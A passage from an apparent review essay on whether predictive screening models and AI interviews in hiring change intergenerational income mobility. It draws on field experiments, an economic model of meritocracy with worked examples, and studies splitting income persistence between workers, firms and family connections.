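| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | 42% | 60% |

In the first row the model copies the recruiters exactly. In the second it does worse than they did, because it never picks the better candidate, whom they occasionally interviewed by chance. In the third these chance interviews are common enough for the model to learn from the better candidate's record, and it picks that candidate every time. The model switches to the unconventional candidate when recruiters choose that candidate a third of the time. If the conventional candidate's chance of passing were only 10%, one time in seven would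 be enough. This illustrates Cowgill's more general result that large mistakes need less noise to correct than small ones.

The usual test of a model, how well it fits past data, is therefore misleading when the goal is to reduce bias. A model that copies consistent, biased recruiters fits their records very well, and a model can reduce bias most in situations where its fit looks poor.

The argument holds only if the interviews are reasonably fair. Suppose interviewers wrongly fail half of the unconventional candidates who deserve to pass. In the third row, the unconventional offer rate would fall to 12%, below the conventional 18%, and the model would choose the wrong type. Even if recruiters picked at random, the two types would tie at 15%. Cowgill proves that beyond some level of bias in how evaluators record success, no amount of inconsistency in selection helps. This seems possible at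 Rivera's firms, where interviewers favoured the affluent.

The accidents must also be real accidents, not choices based on strengths the database didn't record, like the exceptional letters in the university example. And a model that makes selection consistent leaves fewer accidents for the next model to learn from. Cowgill suggests that firms experiment deliberately instead, as exploration algorithms do.

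### The CV-screening experiment

Cowgill tested the theory at a large company hiring software engineers in one location. The company had trained a model on four years of applications, using education, work history, skills and the words in each CV. The model predicted whether an applicant would receive an offer, an outcome that reflected both past selection and interview performance. Over roughly a year it scored about 40,000 new applications and gave about 800 at least a 10% chance of an offer. A virtual coin flip then determined whether each of the 800 applicants got an automatic interview or went through the normal process, in which human screeners decided whom to interview. Neither interviewers nor candidates knew about the experiment.

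Screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway. The automatic interviews added another 30%, mostly people screeners had rejected as unqualified, and the rest had withdrawn. Of the extra candidates, 37% passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted.

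Cowgill reports that the gains came from non-traditional candidates, including graduates of non-elite colleges, people without a referral and people without work experience. This finding matters most for mobility but is the least well supported. Cowgill states it in the introduction to the 2020 draft, but the sections meant to break down the results by type of candidate and test the role of noise contain only headings. A non-elite degree and a lack of referrals are also only proxies for parental background. Still, the experiment shows that a crude model, trained on the employer's own past offers, found good candidates whom experienced screeners had rejected.

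### AI interviews and AI assessment

Newer experiments test AI in interviews rather than CV screening. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel attribute this partly to the AI's interviews varying less in structure while still responding to each applicant. Chicago Booth adds that applicants reported gender discrimination half as often after an AI interview as after a human one.

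An increase in total offers may not reach people from poorer families. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on who gets chosen. A widely used commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. Underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, made up 32% of those interviewed, 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's. Men made up 59% of those interviewed, 63% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's.

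A year later, Avery and colleagues checked LinkedIn to see which applicants had found a new job or role. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were about 7 percentage points more likely to have found one, compared with about 4 points for the recruiters' scores. Both scores were weak predictors, and the AI score explained only about 2% of the variation. The result may also be partly circular, because over 60% of the Fortune 100 used the platform and some applicants may have got their new jobs by doing well on the same tool.

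The tool's developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so its label wasn't job performance either. It may have done better than individual recruiters because it averaged out their inconsistencies. For example, recruiters' scores for later questions closely followed their score for the first, and the AI's did so much less. The tool also reads only a transcript, so it can't react to a candidate's accent, although it can still react to vocabulary and turns of phrase.

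Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested AI as an adviser to recruiters in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for junior technical jobs completed an AI interview, and recruiters received the resulting report for half of their candidates. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed a final interview with a manager who did not know how they had been chosen, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. Only 140 people reached the final interview, so the 17.5-point gap has a standard error of 8.5 points. Recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker CVs and stronger demonstrated skills.

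That is encouraging for applicants whose parents could not arrange internships. The second experiment had 34,493 applicants for one job. Those who ranked much higher on the AI interview than on their CV averaged 2.7 years' experience, compared with 5.6 years for those who ranked much lower. But the first group was also younger, so the difference may reflect age more than family background. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the system.

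In both studies, many applicants did not complete the interview. Three quarters of those invited in Aka and colleagues' second experiment did not complete it. In Avery and colleagues' study, 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview, 68% when a person interviewed them by video call, and 40% when they had to record answers alone. Women were about 5 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. If applicants with less free time or no quiet room drop out more often, even an interview that treats everyone alike could narrow access, but neither study measured this.

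The table shows what each experiment could detect.

| Study | Who did the screening | What the researchers knew about background |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and Tilcsik | People | Signals of parental background and gender on invented CVs |
| USC Schaeffer Center | People | Signals of parental background and gender on invented CVs |
| Cowgill | Model or people, then human interviewers | Sex, race, college, referral |
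| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or human interviewer, then human recruiters | Gender |
| Aka and colleagues | Recruiters with or without an AI report | Age, gender, education, country |
| Avery and colleagues | AI and recruiters scoring the same interviews | Gender, race, education |

Separate experiments provide the evidence that people favour privileged applicants and the evidence that models choose better or more varied people. The experiments on models did not record the income or occupation of applicants' parents. A model could raise the share of Black and Hispanic hires by choosing mostly those with professional parents, and it would still appear to widen access in these experiments.

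### Is a biased model easier to correct than a biased manager?

Another argument for models doesn't require them to be fair at the outset. It holds that employers can find and fix a model's bias more easily than a manager's. Rivera and Tilcsik had to apply to 316 offices to detect a preference, and even then they learned only about the offices as a group, because any one office might have had other reasons for rejecting an applicant. An employer can run the same CV through its model twice, changing tennis to bowling, and compare the scores. It can do this for ten thousand CVs overnight. The same test wouldn't work on a manager, who would notice the repeated CV.

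Models can also be quicker to correct than human screeners. An employer that removes an input, or changes the outcome the model is trained to predict, alters the score of every later applicant, while retraining managers is slow and may miss the problem. Teasdale, in *The Unseen Potential Bias Around Socioeconomic Background in Assessment and Selection*, found that many British recruiters had been trained on accents and communication styles, but that the training rarely covered the tests and interview questions they used.

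Cowgill points out that publishing a model's workings is not enough to test it properly. Suppose recruiters mark applicants down by 20 points for having no referral and the model marks them down by 5. The model's weights would show a penalty, yet switching to the model would help those applicants. In Cowgill's experiment, the weights often had the opposite sign from the actual effects of using the model. Swapping words on a CV shows how a cue changes the model's score, but not whether it would have changed a recruiter's judgement more. It also cannot reveal the errors that selective labels hide.

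Someone also has to want to test a model for class bias. Contexts' *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs* notes that social class is not a protected status in American employment law, so employers may consider it when they hire and have less legal reason to test for it than for race or sex. Outsiders may be unable to test at all. Even Aka and colleagues, two of whom were inside the vendor, describe its prompts and scoring rules as proprietary and say they had no access to its internals. Teasdale reports that more employers in Britain now collect data on applicants' backgrounds, which would make such tests possible. The main reason to insist on them, also from Teasdale, is that a standardised assessment that rewards polish disadvantages applicants who lack it more consistently than a mixed group of interviewers would. A model could be easier to correct than a manager, but if nobody tests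 it, it spreads one manager's mistake across the whole firm.

### When people still make the final choice

A model that screens CVs does not change how interviewers choose among the candidates it shortlists. Suppose a model shortlists 50 people from privileged families and 50 equally able people from modest ones, and interviewers who value polish pass 40% of the first group and 20% of the second. Two thirds of the hires will come from privileged families, even though the shortlist was fair.

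The gains in Cowgill's experiment remained after human interviews. Interviewers even rated the model's candidates higher on cultural fit and leadership, where one might expect them to favor polish. But these were software jobs, and Aka and colleagues also studied technical jobs, where interviewers can check whether a candidate can do the work. Interviewers may choose differently at banks and law firms where employees' manners are part of what clients pay for.

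The distinction between advising and deciding is also unclear in practice. Cowgill's screeners agreed with the model in 60% of cases when they did not know its recommendation, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. When they knew it had recommended an interview, they agreed in 85%. Human review may therefore correct fewer of a model's mistakes, and reintroduce fewer of the screeners' own, than it appears to.

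The company in that experiment had no fixed number of vacancies and made an offer to anyone who passed. The unconventional recruits therefore displaced no other applicants, and their success is weak evidence of how a model would divide a limited number of places.

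## The case that more accurate screening lowers mobility even when it is unbiased

Suppose a screening model has fair labels, gives no weight to family background, and finds good candidates whom recruiters overlook. It could still tie children's incomes more closely to their parents', because employers who recognise skill more accurately pay more for it, and richer parents spend more on developing their children's skills.

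Comerford, Rodríguez Mora and Watts (2022) developed this argument as an economic model in *Meritocracy and the inheritance of advantage*. The model describes how employers set pay and doesn't include screening software, but its central quantity is how accurately employers can judge an applicant's skill, which vendors promise their screening models will improve.

### What Young meant by meritocracy

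The British sociologist Michael Young coined the word "meritocracy" in 1958 as a warning. Comerford, Rodríguez Mora and Watts (2017) summarise the book that introduced it in *The Rise of Meritocracy and the Inheritance of Advantage*, an earlier version of the same work. The book is an imaginary history of Britain, supposedly written in 2033, in which people get jobs because of their talent and never because of their birth. High rewards for talent widen income gaps, schools adapt to families who can pay, and the supposed author dies in a revolt by the people left behind. Young was reacting to a real system that examined children at eleven and sorted them into three types of school.

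Comerford and colleagues use "meritocracy" in Young's sense. They call a society more meritocratic if employers have better direct information about what people can do, whatever their background. This information might come from ability tests, performance measures used across the school system, or a ranking of schools that sort their pupils. Meritocracy in this sense rewards skill that people already have, which Durlauf (2026), in *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*, distinguishes from choosing whoever would contribute most in future. Many people use "meritocracy" to mean an end to nepotism, which the model treats as a separate change with a different effect.

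### How the model works

Each family has one parent and one child. As in the opening section's version of Becker and Tomes's theory, parents cannot borrow for a child's education, and they all choose to invest the same fraction of their income in it. The child's skill is then

log skill = constant + α · log parental income + ω.

As before, α is the percentage by which skill rises when investment rises by 1%, and it lies between 0 and 1. Talent or luck is ω, which in this model is unrelated to the parents. Its variance, Vω, measures how much children differ for reasons other than money.

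Firms see only a noisy signal of a worker's skill, such as a test result, and a noisy signal of the parents' earnings, such as an address or an accent. The noise has variance Vm in the skill signal and Va in the parental signal, and a lower variance means a more accurate signal. Competition makes firms pay each worker a wage equal to the worker's expected productivity, given the two signals.

A firm works out this expectation in two steps. It starts with the parental signal, because it knows that richer parents buy more education. How far it trusts that signal depends on

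βa = Vy / (Vy + Va),

where Vy is the variance of log income among the parents. If parents' incomes hardly differ, or the signal is very noisy, βa is near zero. The firm then turns to the skill signal, and gives it the weight

βm = U / (U + Vm), with U = α²βaVa + Vω.

U is the firm's uncertainty about the worker's skill after it has used the parental signal. The remaining weight, 1 − βm, goes to the guess based on parents.

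The IGE follows from asking what happens to a child whose parents earn 1% more. On average the child's skill is α% higher, so the skill signal is α% higher, and the firm passes on a fraction βm of that in pay. The parental signal is also 1% higher. The firm raises its estimate of the parents' income by βa%, and its guess about the child's skill by α times that, and it passes on the fraction 1 − βm. Adding the two gives

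ρ = α[βa(1 − βm) + βm].

The expression in square brackets cannot exceed 1, so the IGE cannot exceed α. The IGE equals α when firms either observe skill perfectly or know exactly what the parents earned.

### Why better information of either kind raises persistence

Comerford and colleagues proved that a fall in either kind of noise raises both inequality and the IGE in the long run. This is unsurprising for the parental signal, since firms that can identify the children of the rich will pay them more. The result for skill is less obvious. It is easiest to see when firms know nothing about parents, because βa is then zero and the IGE is just αβm.

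Take α = 0.5 and Vω = 1. Let Vh be the variance of log skill among children. Three relations describe the long run:

- Vh = 0.25·Vy + 1, because a quarter (α²) of the variance in parents' log incomes carries over into skill.
- βm = Vh / (Vh + Vm), the weight on the skill signal.
- Vy = βm·Vh, because pay differs only as far as firms can detect differences in skill.

Putting the third relation into the first gives Vh = 1/(1 − 0.25βm), and putting that into the second gives

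0.25·Vm·βm² − (1 + Vm)·βm + 1 = 0.

With a noise variance of 1, the solution below 1 is βm = 0.536, so the IGE is 0.268. If the noise variance falls to 0.25, βm rises to 0.835 and the IGE to 0.417. With no noise, βm is 1 and the IGE is 0.5. For Nina, whose parents earn half the average, reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 lowers her expected income from 17% below average to 25% below.

Nobody in this example discriminates against Nina. Firms with a noisy signal know that high and low scores are often due to luck, so they pay everybody closer to the average. With a more accurate signal, they pay high scorers more and low scorers less. Children of richer parents are more skilled on average, so their average pay rises.

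The effects also feed back across generations, because wider pay gaps in one generation lead to wider gaps in what its members spend on their children, and firms facing a more varied set of applicants put still more weight on the signals. In the example, the variance of log income rises from 0.62 to 0.95 in the first generation and then to 1.06, so feedback adds about a third to the initial increase. It adds much less to the IGE, which rises to 0.411 immediately and then gradually to 0.417.

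This is one explanation for what economists call the Great Gatsby curve, the tendency for countries with more inequality to have less mobility. An older explanation is that education systems differ in how much parents' money improves their children's skills, which is a difference in α in this notation. Comerford and colleagues show that the curve could appear even if α were the same everywhere, if employers had better information in some places than in others.

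If firms also see the parental signal, the example changes as follows. The parental noise variance is 1 in the second and third rows.

| | Skill noise 1 | Skill noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| IGE, no parental signal | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| IGE, with parental signal | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Part of that IGE due to firms rewarding the parental signal | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Better information about skill roughly halves the reward for simply having rich parents, and the IGE still rises, because the reward for skill that rich parents paid for grows by more. An auditor who compared equally skilled applicants from rich and poor families would record an improvement. (The reward for background does not always shrink. If firms begin with very poor information about skill, a small improvement can raise it, because greater inequality makes parental income more worth knowing.)

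### Who gains when the signal is noisy

Noise in screening raises measured mobility by pulling everyone's pay towards the average. This helps the less skilled at the expense of the more skilled, whatever their parents earned, so it does not follow that poor families should hope for bad screening. The table uses the example without a parental signal and covers children whose talent is average, or one standard deviation above or below average.

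| Child | Expected income, noise 1 | Expected income, noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents at half the average, average talent | 17% below average | 25% below average |
| Parents at half the average, high talent | 42% above | 73% above |
| Parents at twice the average, average talent | 20% above | 34% above |
| Parents at twice the average, low talent | 30% below | 42% below |

More accurate screening benefits anyone with above-average skill, relative to the average. An exceptionally talented child from a poor neighbourhood does much better under it, and a low-skilled child of rich parents does worse. But only about 36% of children whose parents earn half the average have above-average skill, compared with about 64% of those whose parents earn twice the average. This difference raises the intergenerational elasticity (IGE), which means mobility falls.

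This also explains how the access position and this one can both be right about the same tool. In Cowgill's experiment, a model found capable software engineers whom recruiters had turned away, people who belong in the second row of the table. People in the first row are harder to notice, because a firm that stops overestimating someone doesn't call them.

More accurate screening also leads parents to invest more in education, because they invest only as far as employers notice the result. In the example, the share of income that families invest is proportional to βm, so it rises by 56% when the noise falls. If employers had no direct information about skill, parents would have no reason to invest in it, and Comerford and colleagues point out that the economy would produce nothing. If employers had no parental signal either, mobility would be complete but worthless, because there would be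 no income to earn.

Extra investment makes later generations richer. By the model's equation for average income, the typical income in the example ends up about 12% higher once the economy has settled. Before the change, a child whose parents earned half the typical income could expect to earn 83% of the typical income. Afterwards, such a child could expect 75% of the new typical income, which is 84% of the old one. Relative mobility has fallen a good deal, but the child's expected income has hardly changed. Whether this counts as a loss depends on whether one cares more about relative or absolute mobility.

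### Favouritism works in the opposite direction

In the opening section's example, by contrast, perfect measurement of productivity lowered the IGE. Employers there already paid for skill in full and added a reward for family background, γ, so better measurement could only remove that reward.

Comerford and colleagues consider this kind of reward in an appendix to the 2022 paper, under the name "cronyism". Firms there have no parental signal to reason from, and simply overpay the children of the rich. If pay depends on parental income with weight γ and on expected productivity with weight 1 − γ, the IGE becomes

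ρ = γ + (1 − γ)αβm.

A real screening model might raise mobility by replacing recruiters who show favouritism, and lower it by measuring skill with less noise. Suppose it removes favouritism completely (γ = 0) and cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, with α still 0.5 and no other randomness in pay. The IGE is then 0.42, whatever γ was before. Without the model, it would have been 0.34 if γ were 0.1, 0.41 if γ were 0.2 and 0.48 if γ were 0.3. So mobility falls if there was little favouritism to remove, barely changes if γ was about 0.2, and rises if there was a lot.

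These figures are invented, but they show which two measurements would settle the disagreement between the access position and this one. The first is how much employers now overvalue background, for which the experiments on CVs give no general figure. The second is how much noise a model would remove.

Nybom and Stuhler (2024), in *Interpreting Trends in Intergenerational Mobility*, found that a single change in the economy can raise mobility and then lower it over several generations, so a decline today may result from an earlier improvement. Their 2013 discussion paper gave a shift towards a more meritocratic economy as an example. Their model is different from the one used here, but mobility also rises and then falls in the favouritism example. The table shows how the correlation between parents' and children's log incomes evolves after a change that only improves accuracy and after one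 that also removes a γ of 0.2.

| Generation of children | Accuracy improves | Accuracy improves and favouritism ends |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| First | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Long run | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the right-hand column, the correlation falls for the first generation, which looks like a large gain in mobility. Their parents earned fairly similar amounts under the old rules and so gave them fairly similar starts, while the children's own pay spreads out according to skill, much of which is their own talent. The next generation grows up with parents whose incomes differ widely, and the correlation returns almost to where it began. The IGE doesn't show this change, since it stays between 0.41 and 0.42 throughout. A researcher who used ranks to measure the effect of new screening tools on the first cohort would probably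 report a gain in mobility, and would need another thirty years to find out that it had faded.

### What data from countries and regions add

Comerford and colleagues applied the 2022 model to fifteen rich countries. For each country, they found the values of βa and βm that best reproduced the IGE, the variance of log income and the share of national income spent on education. Including education spending lets them tell the two kinds of information apart, because only accurate information about skill gives parents a strong reason to invest in education.

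| Country | IGE | Variance of log income | Education spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.47 | 0.85 | 7.00% |
| Italy | 0.50 | 0.86 | 5.11% |
| Denmark | 0.15 | 0.57 | 8.03% |

The United States and Italy look alike on the first two measures. Because Americans spend more on education, the model attributes American persistence mostly to accurate rewards for skill, and Italian persistence more to rewards for parental income. The United States has the highest βm of the fifteen countries. Education spending alone doesn't determine these estimates. Denmark spends more than the United States, but because its inequality is low, the 2017 version estimates that information there is poorer about both skill and parents.

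The economists call this an illustration and not a test, with good reason. Its conclusion about Italy depends a lot on the value of α, which they assumed. When they let the fitting procedure choose α, the result was above 1, a range in which the model can have several long-run outcomes, one of them with infinite inequality, so they set it to 0.5. But α is the ceiling on the IGE, and Italy's IGE is already 0.50. The model can only approach that figure if Italian firms have nearly perfect information about either skill or parents, and low education spending rules out skill.

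The Italian data may be wrong too. *And Yet It Moves* (Acciari, Polo and Violante, 2022) used tax returns and found more mobility in Italy than earlier survey-based work had suggested. It estimates a rank-rank slope of 0.22 for Italy, against 0.34 for the United States and 0.18 for Denmark. (The table in the opening section gives 0.300 for Italy, from a different study.) If Italy is closer to Denmark than to the United States, then Italy and the United States are not equally immobile, and there is no longer a need to distinguish the causes of equal immobility in the two countries.

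A later paper, *Meritocracy and Inherited Advantage in the United States* (Comerford, Rodríguez Mora and Watts, 2024), avoids some of these problems by staying within one country. It fits the model to average income, inequality and the rank-rank slope in 709 commuting zones, which are local labour markets. This time the estimated α is a reasonable 0.43. The fitted slopes match the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.96, but the correlations for average income and inequality are only about 0.6. The paper gives each zone an index of "merit", which measures how strongly firms there reward skill, and an index of "advantage", which measures how strongly they reward parental background.

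Zones with more merit had more mobility, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The economists' explanation is that zones with more merit tend to have less advantage, which raises their mobility. With advantage held fixed, a zone with merit one standard deviation higher had a rank-rank slope 0.19 standard deviations higher, meaning less mobility. The corresponding figure for advantage was 1.02. The economists concluded that low mobility in American regions comes mainly from labour markets that favour the children of the rich directly, which fits poorly with the 2022 description of America as an immobile meritocracy.

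This is the best empirical evidence for the argument, but it isn't strong. It suggests that accuracy has a real effect, though a small one compared with background. Both indices are computed from the same slopes that the regression uses them to explain, so some of the relationship is built in, and the paper explicitly makes no causal claim. The fit also implies that parents discount the future by about 35% a year, which is hard to believe. But the indices correlate in plausible ways with data not used in the fitting: merit is higher in urban zones with many migrants and active labour markets, and advantage is higher in racially segregated zones with more violent crime.

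### How much depends on schools and on α

The model has no public schools or redistribution, so parents pay for all education. In reality, governments pay for most of it, including most of the 7% of national income that the country exercise treats as American parents' investment. The 2017 version gives private spending as about 1.5%. Repeating the exercise with private spending alone still gave a higher reward for skill in the United States than in Italy.

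Comerford and colleagues argue that public schooling would weaken the mechanism without reversing it, as long as some inequality and some private investment remain. That seems right, but how much it weakens matters for deciding whether to worry. Good public schools make a child's skill depend less on parental income, which lowers α. In the worked example, more accurate screening raises the IGE from 0.27 to 0.42 at α = 0.5, from 0.21 to 0.34 at α = 0.41 (a 2017 estimate from American regions), and from 0.10 to 0.16 at α = 0.2. A country with equal schools could adopt very accurate screening with little loss of mobility.

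The model also omits inherited talent. Including it would strengthen the argument, because accurate screening would then reward inherited talent as well as education, and the Dutch adoption results suggest that this could matter a lot. Another omission weakens the argument. Firms in the model set pay once and never learn more about a worker, whereas real employers watch people work. If they discover within a few years what somebody can do, pay will come to reflect skill anyway, and a better screening model only makes that happen sooner. Comerford and colleagues defend the simplification by citing research which finds that first jobs have lasting effects on earnings. The argument is therefore strongest for occupations in which the first job determines later ones.

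### What follows for a firm that buys a better model

None of this work deals with a firm choosing software, so applying it to that choice is an inference. Vm describes what employers across the labour market know about an applicant, and in the model all firms see the same signals, so one company with a private, more accurate score would barely change it. At first, that company could hire skilled people whom its competitors underrate, including some from modest backgrounds. If competitors then bought similar tools, or the same tool from the same vendor, pay would follow skill across the market. Parents who could afford it would respond by spending more on their children's skills, and the gap would appear in the children's generation.

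Even a well-designed experiment inside one company cannot detect this. Cowgill's experiment could not show what would happen if every employer adopted such a model, let alone how parents would respond.

The company would also need to know what its model has become better at measuring. A score that improves because the software now uses school names and hobbies may mostly contain better information about parents. That raises persistence and, unlike better information about skill, gives families little extra reason to invest. In the theoretical model, removing such proxies lowers persistence, but by less as the skill signal improves. In the example with both signals, removing them lowers the IGE from 0.35 to 0.27 when the skill noise is 1, and from 0.46 to 0.42 when it is 0.25.

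Selection matters more at universities because they also teach the people they select. The 2017 version of the paper mentions admission as a parallel case, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has limited places and the people it admits receive a lifelong bonus, even if the admissions team overrated some of them. An accurate admissions model would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also give more of the places, and the teaching that comes with them, to applicants whose parents had already paid for the most preparation.

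## How much inherited advantage passes through admissions and hiring

According to the fourth position, biased, fair and very accurate models will all leave the persistence of income across generations roughly unchanged, because selection controls too little of the link between parents' and children's incomes. A lot of advantage is certainly in place by the time a model sees an application. In *The Determinants of Income Segregation and Intergenerational Mobility*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2020) found that only 3.7% of American children who score above 1300 out of 1600 on the SAT, a college entrance test, come from the poorest fifth of families. They attribute much of this scarcity to schools, neighbourhoods and other conditions that accumulate from birth, and they note that college takes up less than a quarter of the time most children spend in formal education.

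Selection could still matter. Economists have recently used tax records that link parents, children and employers to estimate how much inherited advantage passes through a person's employer, occupation or college. None of these studies involves a screening model, but their estimates give a rough limit on what a model used to select staff or students could change.

### Splitting persistence between workers and employers

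Two equally skilled people can earn different amounts because one of them works for a firm that pays everybody more. Economists separate the firm's effect on pay from the worker's by following people who change jobs. If workers who move from firm A to firm B typically gain 10%, and those who move the other way lose 10%, economists attribute the difference to the firms. They model each person's log pay as the sum of a worker part, which stays with the person from job to job, and a firm premium. The premium is the firm's value added, meaning how much a job there raises a person's pay, rather than how high the pay is.

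Log pay is the sum of a worker part and a firm premium, so regressing each on parents' log income gives two slopes that add up to the IGE. Zohar (2022) presented early results from Israel in which an IGE of 0.415 split into 0.344 for the worker part and 0.071 for the firm premium. A child whose father earned twice the average could expect to earn about 33% more than average, or 27% more if the child worked for firms with average premiums.

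The firm share was 17% in that early version and 22% in the later paper, Dobbin and Zohar's *Quantifying the Role of Firms in Intergenerational Mobility* (2023). Swedish estimates are higher. In *Firms and the Intergenerational Transmission of Labor Market Advantage*, Engzell and Wilmers attribute about a quarter of the earnings correlation to firms, or 28% of the IGE for sons. Forsberg, Nybom and Stuhler found 31% in *Labor-market Drivers of Intergenerational Earnings Persistence* (2024) and 36% in a 2026 version. In the 2026 version, the share rises to 50% after accounting for experience at some firms raising later pay more than experience at others.

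Laliberté and Whalley studied 970,000 people in Canada born between 1987 and 1989, averaging their income over ages 25 to 29, and found a rank-rank slope of 0.232. The slope fell by half, to 0.115, when they compared only people with the same main employer. That comparison overstates the role of employers, because high-paying firms also hire people who would earn well anywhere. When firm premiums are estimated from job changers instead, the slope falls only to 0.160, so firms account for 31% of persistence.

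Some of this firm share reflects skill, since able people tend to get into better-paying firms. Forsberg and colleagues measured how much, using cognitive and personality scores from Swedish military enlistment tests taken at about 18. Those scores explained only about 30% of the link between parental income and firm premiums at age 25, but half of it at age 40. Children of richer parents start out at better-paying firms than their skills would predict. Their lead in firm pay then widens until their mid-thirties, because of their skills and because they change jobs more often and gain more when they do. Family background therefore seems to matter most, relative to skill, in screening for first jobs.

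### Classmates with different connections

To find out why richer children reach better-paying firms, Laliberté and Whalley compared people who held the same degree in the same field from the same institution but had different connections. Suppose two people graduate in civil engineering from the University of Toronto, and one has a mother who works at a particular construction company. The difference in their chances of working there is an estimate of the connection's effect. Laliberté and Whalley compared people with no education after high school with others from the same locality.

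Having a parent at a firm raised the chance of working there by about 4 percentage points, a very large effect given how small the chance is of working at any one of 230,000 employers. If the parent owned the firm, the increase was about 49 points. A sibling at the firm added about 2 points, a parent's former co-worker 0.4, and a classmate's parent almost nothing. Parents and children may suit the same firms, so Laliberté and Whalley also looked at firms that a parent joined only later. The effect was much smaller for these firms, and close to zero when the parent joined five or more years later.

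They then asked how much of the firm part of persistence each factor could account for:

| Factor | Share of the firm part |
|---|---|
| Education | 45.3% |
| Connections to a parent's employer | 9.3% |
| Connections to a sibling's employer | 2.7% |
| Other connections | 1.2% |
| Unexplained | 41.5% |

All the connections together make up 13.2% (about 15% in the paper's abstract). Parent-owned firms contribute almost nothing, despite the 49 points, because few parents own firms and most family firms pay badly. The exception is the top 1% of families, where parents employ 13% of their working children. There is some evidence of favouritism in such firms, as revenue per worker fell after an owner's child joined and had not recovered five years later.

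*The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers and the Earnings of Young Workers* (Staiger, 2025) found that 29% of people in the United States work for a parent's employer at some point by age 30. These people often have few other options. Even within one family, a child without a college degree is twice as likely to work for a parent's employer as a sibling with one. A simple comparison of earnings would therefore understate the benefit, so Staiger used short-term changes in how much the parent's firm was hiring when the child started work. Young people were more likely to join a parent's firm when it was hiring more, and joining raised their initial earnings by 24%, mostly because these firms paid all their workers more. The gain was more than twice as large for children from the top 40% of families as for those from the bottom 40%.

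Staiger calculates that the elasticity of initial earnings with respect to parental earnings would be 12% lower if nobody worked for a parent's employer. In Canada, all connections together account for about 4% of the rank-rank slope (13.2% of 31%). The gap between these figures is smaller than it looks because Staiger measured earnings in the first stable job, where the elasticity is only about 0.14, so 12% of it is less than 0.02.

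A screening model will often not affect whether people get jobs at a parent's firm, because they may skip the stage at which the model scores everyone else. If the employer scores every applicant with the model and ignores referrals, the model could remove some of this advantage. Otherwise it affects only the competition among applicants without connections.

### A rough bound for hiring

The firm part is 31% of the Canadian slope, and education and connections do not explain 41.5% of that part. That leaves about 13% of the slope for everything else that steers richer children to better-paying firms, including any preference employers have for them over classmates with the same degree.

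If a screening model eliminated all of it, the slope would fall from 0.232 to about 0.202. A child whose parents are at the 20th percentile, like Nina's, would then be expected to rank 6 percentiles below the middle of the Canadian income distribution instead of 7.

The Swedish data give a similar estimate by a different method. Firms account for 31% of the intergenerational elasticity (IGE), and half of that, about 15% of the IGE, is unrelated to skill at 18. The 15% includes the effect of connections, so the comparable Canadian figure is the remainder plus connections, which is 17%.

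Screening probably accounts for much less than the 13%. Laliberté and Whalley note that the unexplained part also includes differences in academic ability between people with the same degree, connections missing from the data, and preferences for different kinds of jobs. Where people live also matters, since a model can't select someone who never hears of the vacancy. Dobbin and Zohar found that place of residence and demographics explain more of the firm part in Israel than education does. An American study, *How Do Neighborhoods and Firms Affect Intergenerational Mobility?* (2026), found that the premium at a child's workplace mainly follows the premiums at the workplaces of parents and neighbours.

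On the other hand, the calculation leaves out several ways in which screening could matter, the largest of which is pay within firms. An employer decides whether somebody joins as a management trainee or a clerk, but both count as employees of the same firm. In an earlier draft, *Parental Income in the Labor Market*, Laliberté and Whalley (2024) estimated that education explains 30% of the earnings gap between children from richer families and their co-workers, and parental connections 4%. Without the adjustment for job changers, such gaps make up about half of the slope, so around a third of all persistence lies inside firms and is explained by neither education nor connections. Much of this must come from ability, hours and promotions, but nobody has measured how much depends on the job a firm first hired someone to do.

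The calculation also assumes that predictive models can't affect the 45% due to education. Some of it is another kind of screening, because employers choose which degrees to reward. A model would weaken this link by giving less weight to the name of a university, and strengthen it by giving more. Education also depends on admissions decisions, although Laliberté and Whalley point out that Canadian universities generally admit students on grades alone.

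In Britain, unemployed people are also 50% more likely to find work if their fathers have jobs. *Employment Prospects across Generations* (2026) estimates that this difference can account for up to 9% of earnings persistence. Again, the estimate covers everything that helps people find jobs, from parents' contacts to how hard they search.

### The larger estimate from occupations

Almgren, Kramer and Sigurdsson (2024), in *It Runs in the Family*, found a considerably higher figure by studying occupations instead of firms. They used records on 696,016 Swedish fathers and sons in 91 occupations. On average, a son was 18 times as likely to enter an occupation if his father worked in it. This could be efficient, if fathers pass on the skills the work requires, or it could mean that the sons of lawyers and doctors face lower barriers than others with the same skills.

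To separate these explanations, Almgren and colleagues used the sons' military test scores. They trained a machine-learning model on the skills of people working in each occupation, leaving out those who had followed their fathers into it. They then used it to predict how much all the other men would earn there and how well they would fit. In their economic model, each man picks the occupation that suits him best after allowing for a cost of entry. The cost is lower in his father's occupation, by the discount needed to reproduce the sons' actual choices. For the median occupation, the discount was 81,000 Swedish kronor, about 27% of a typical year's mid-career earnings.

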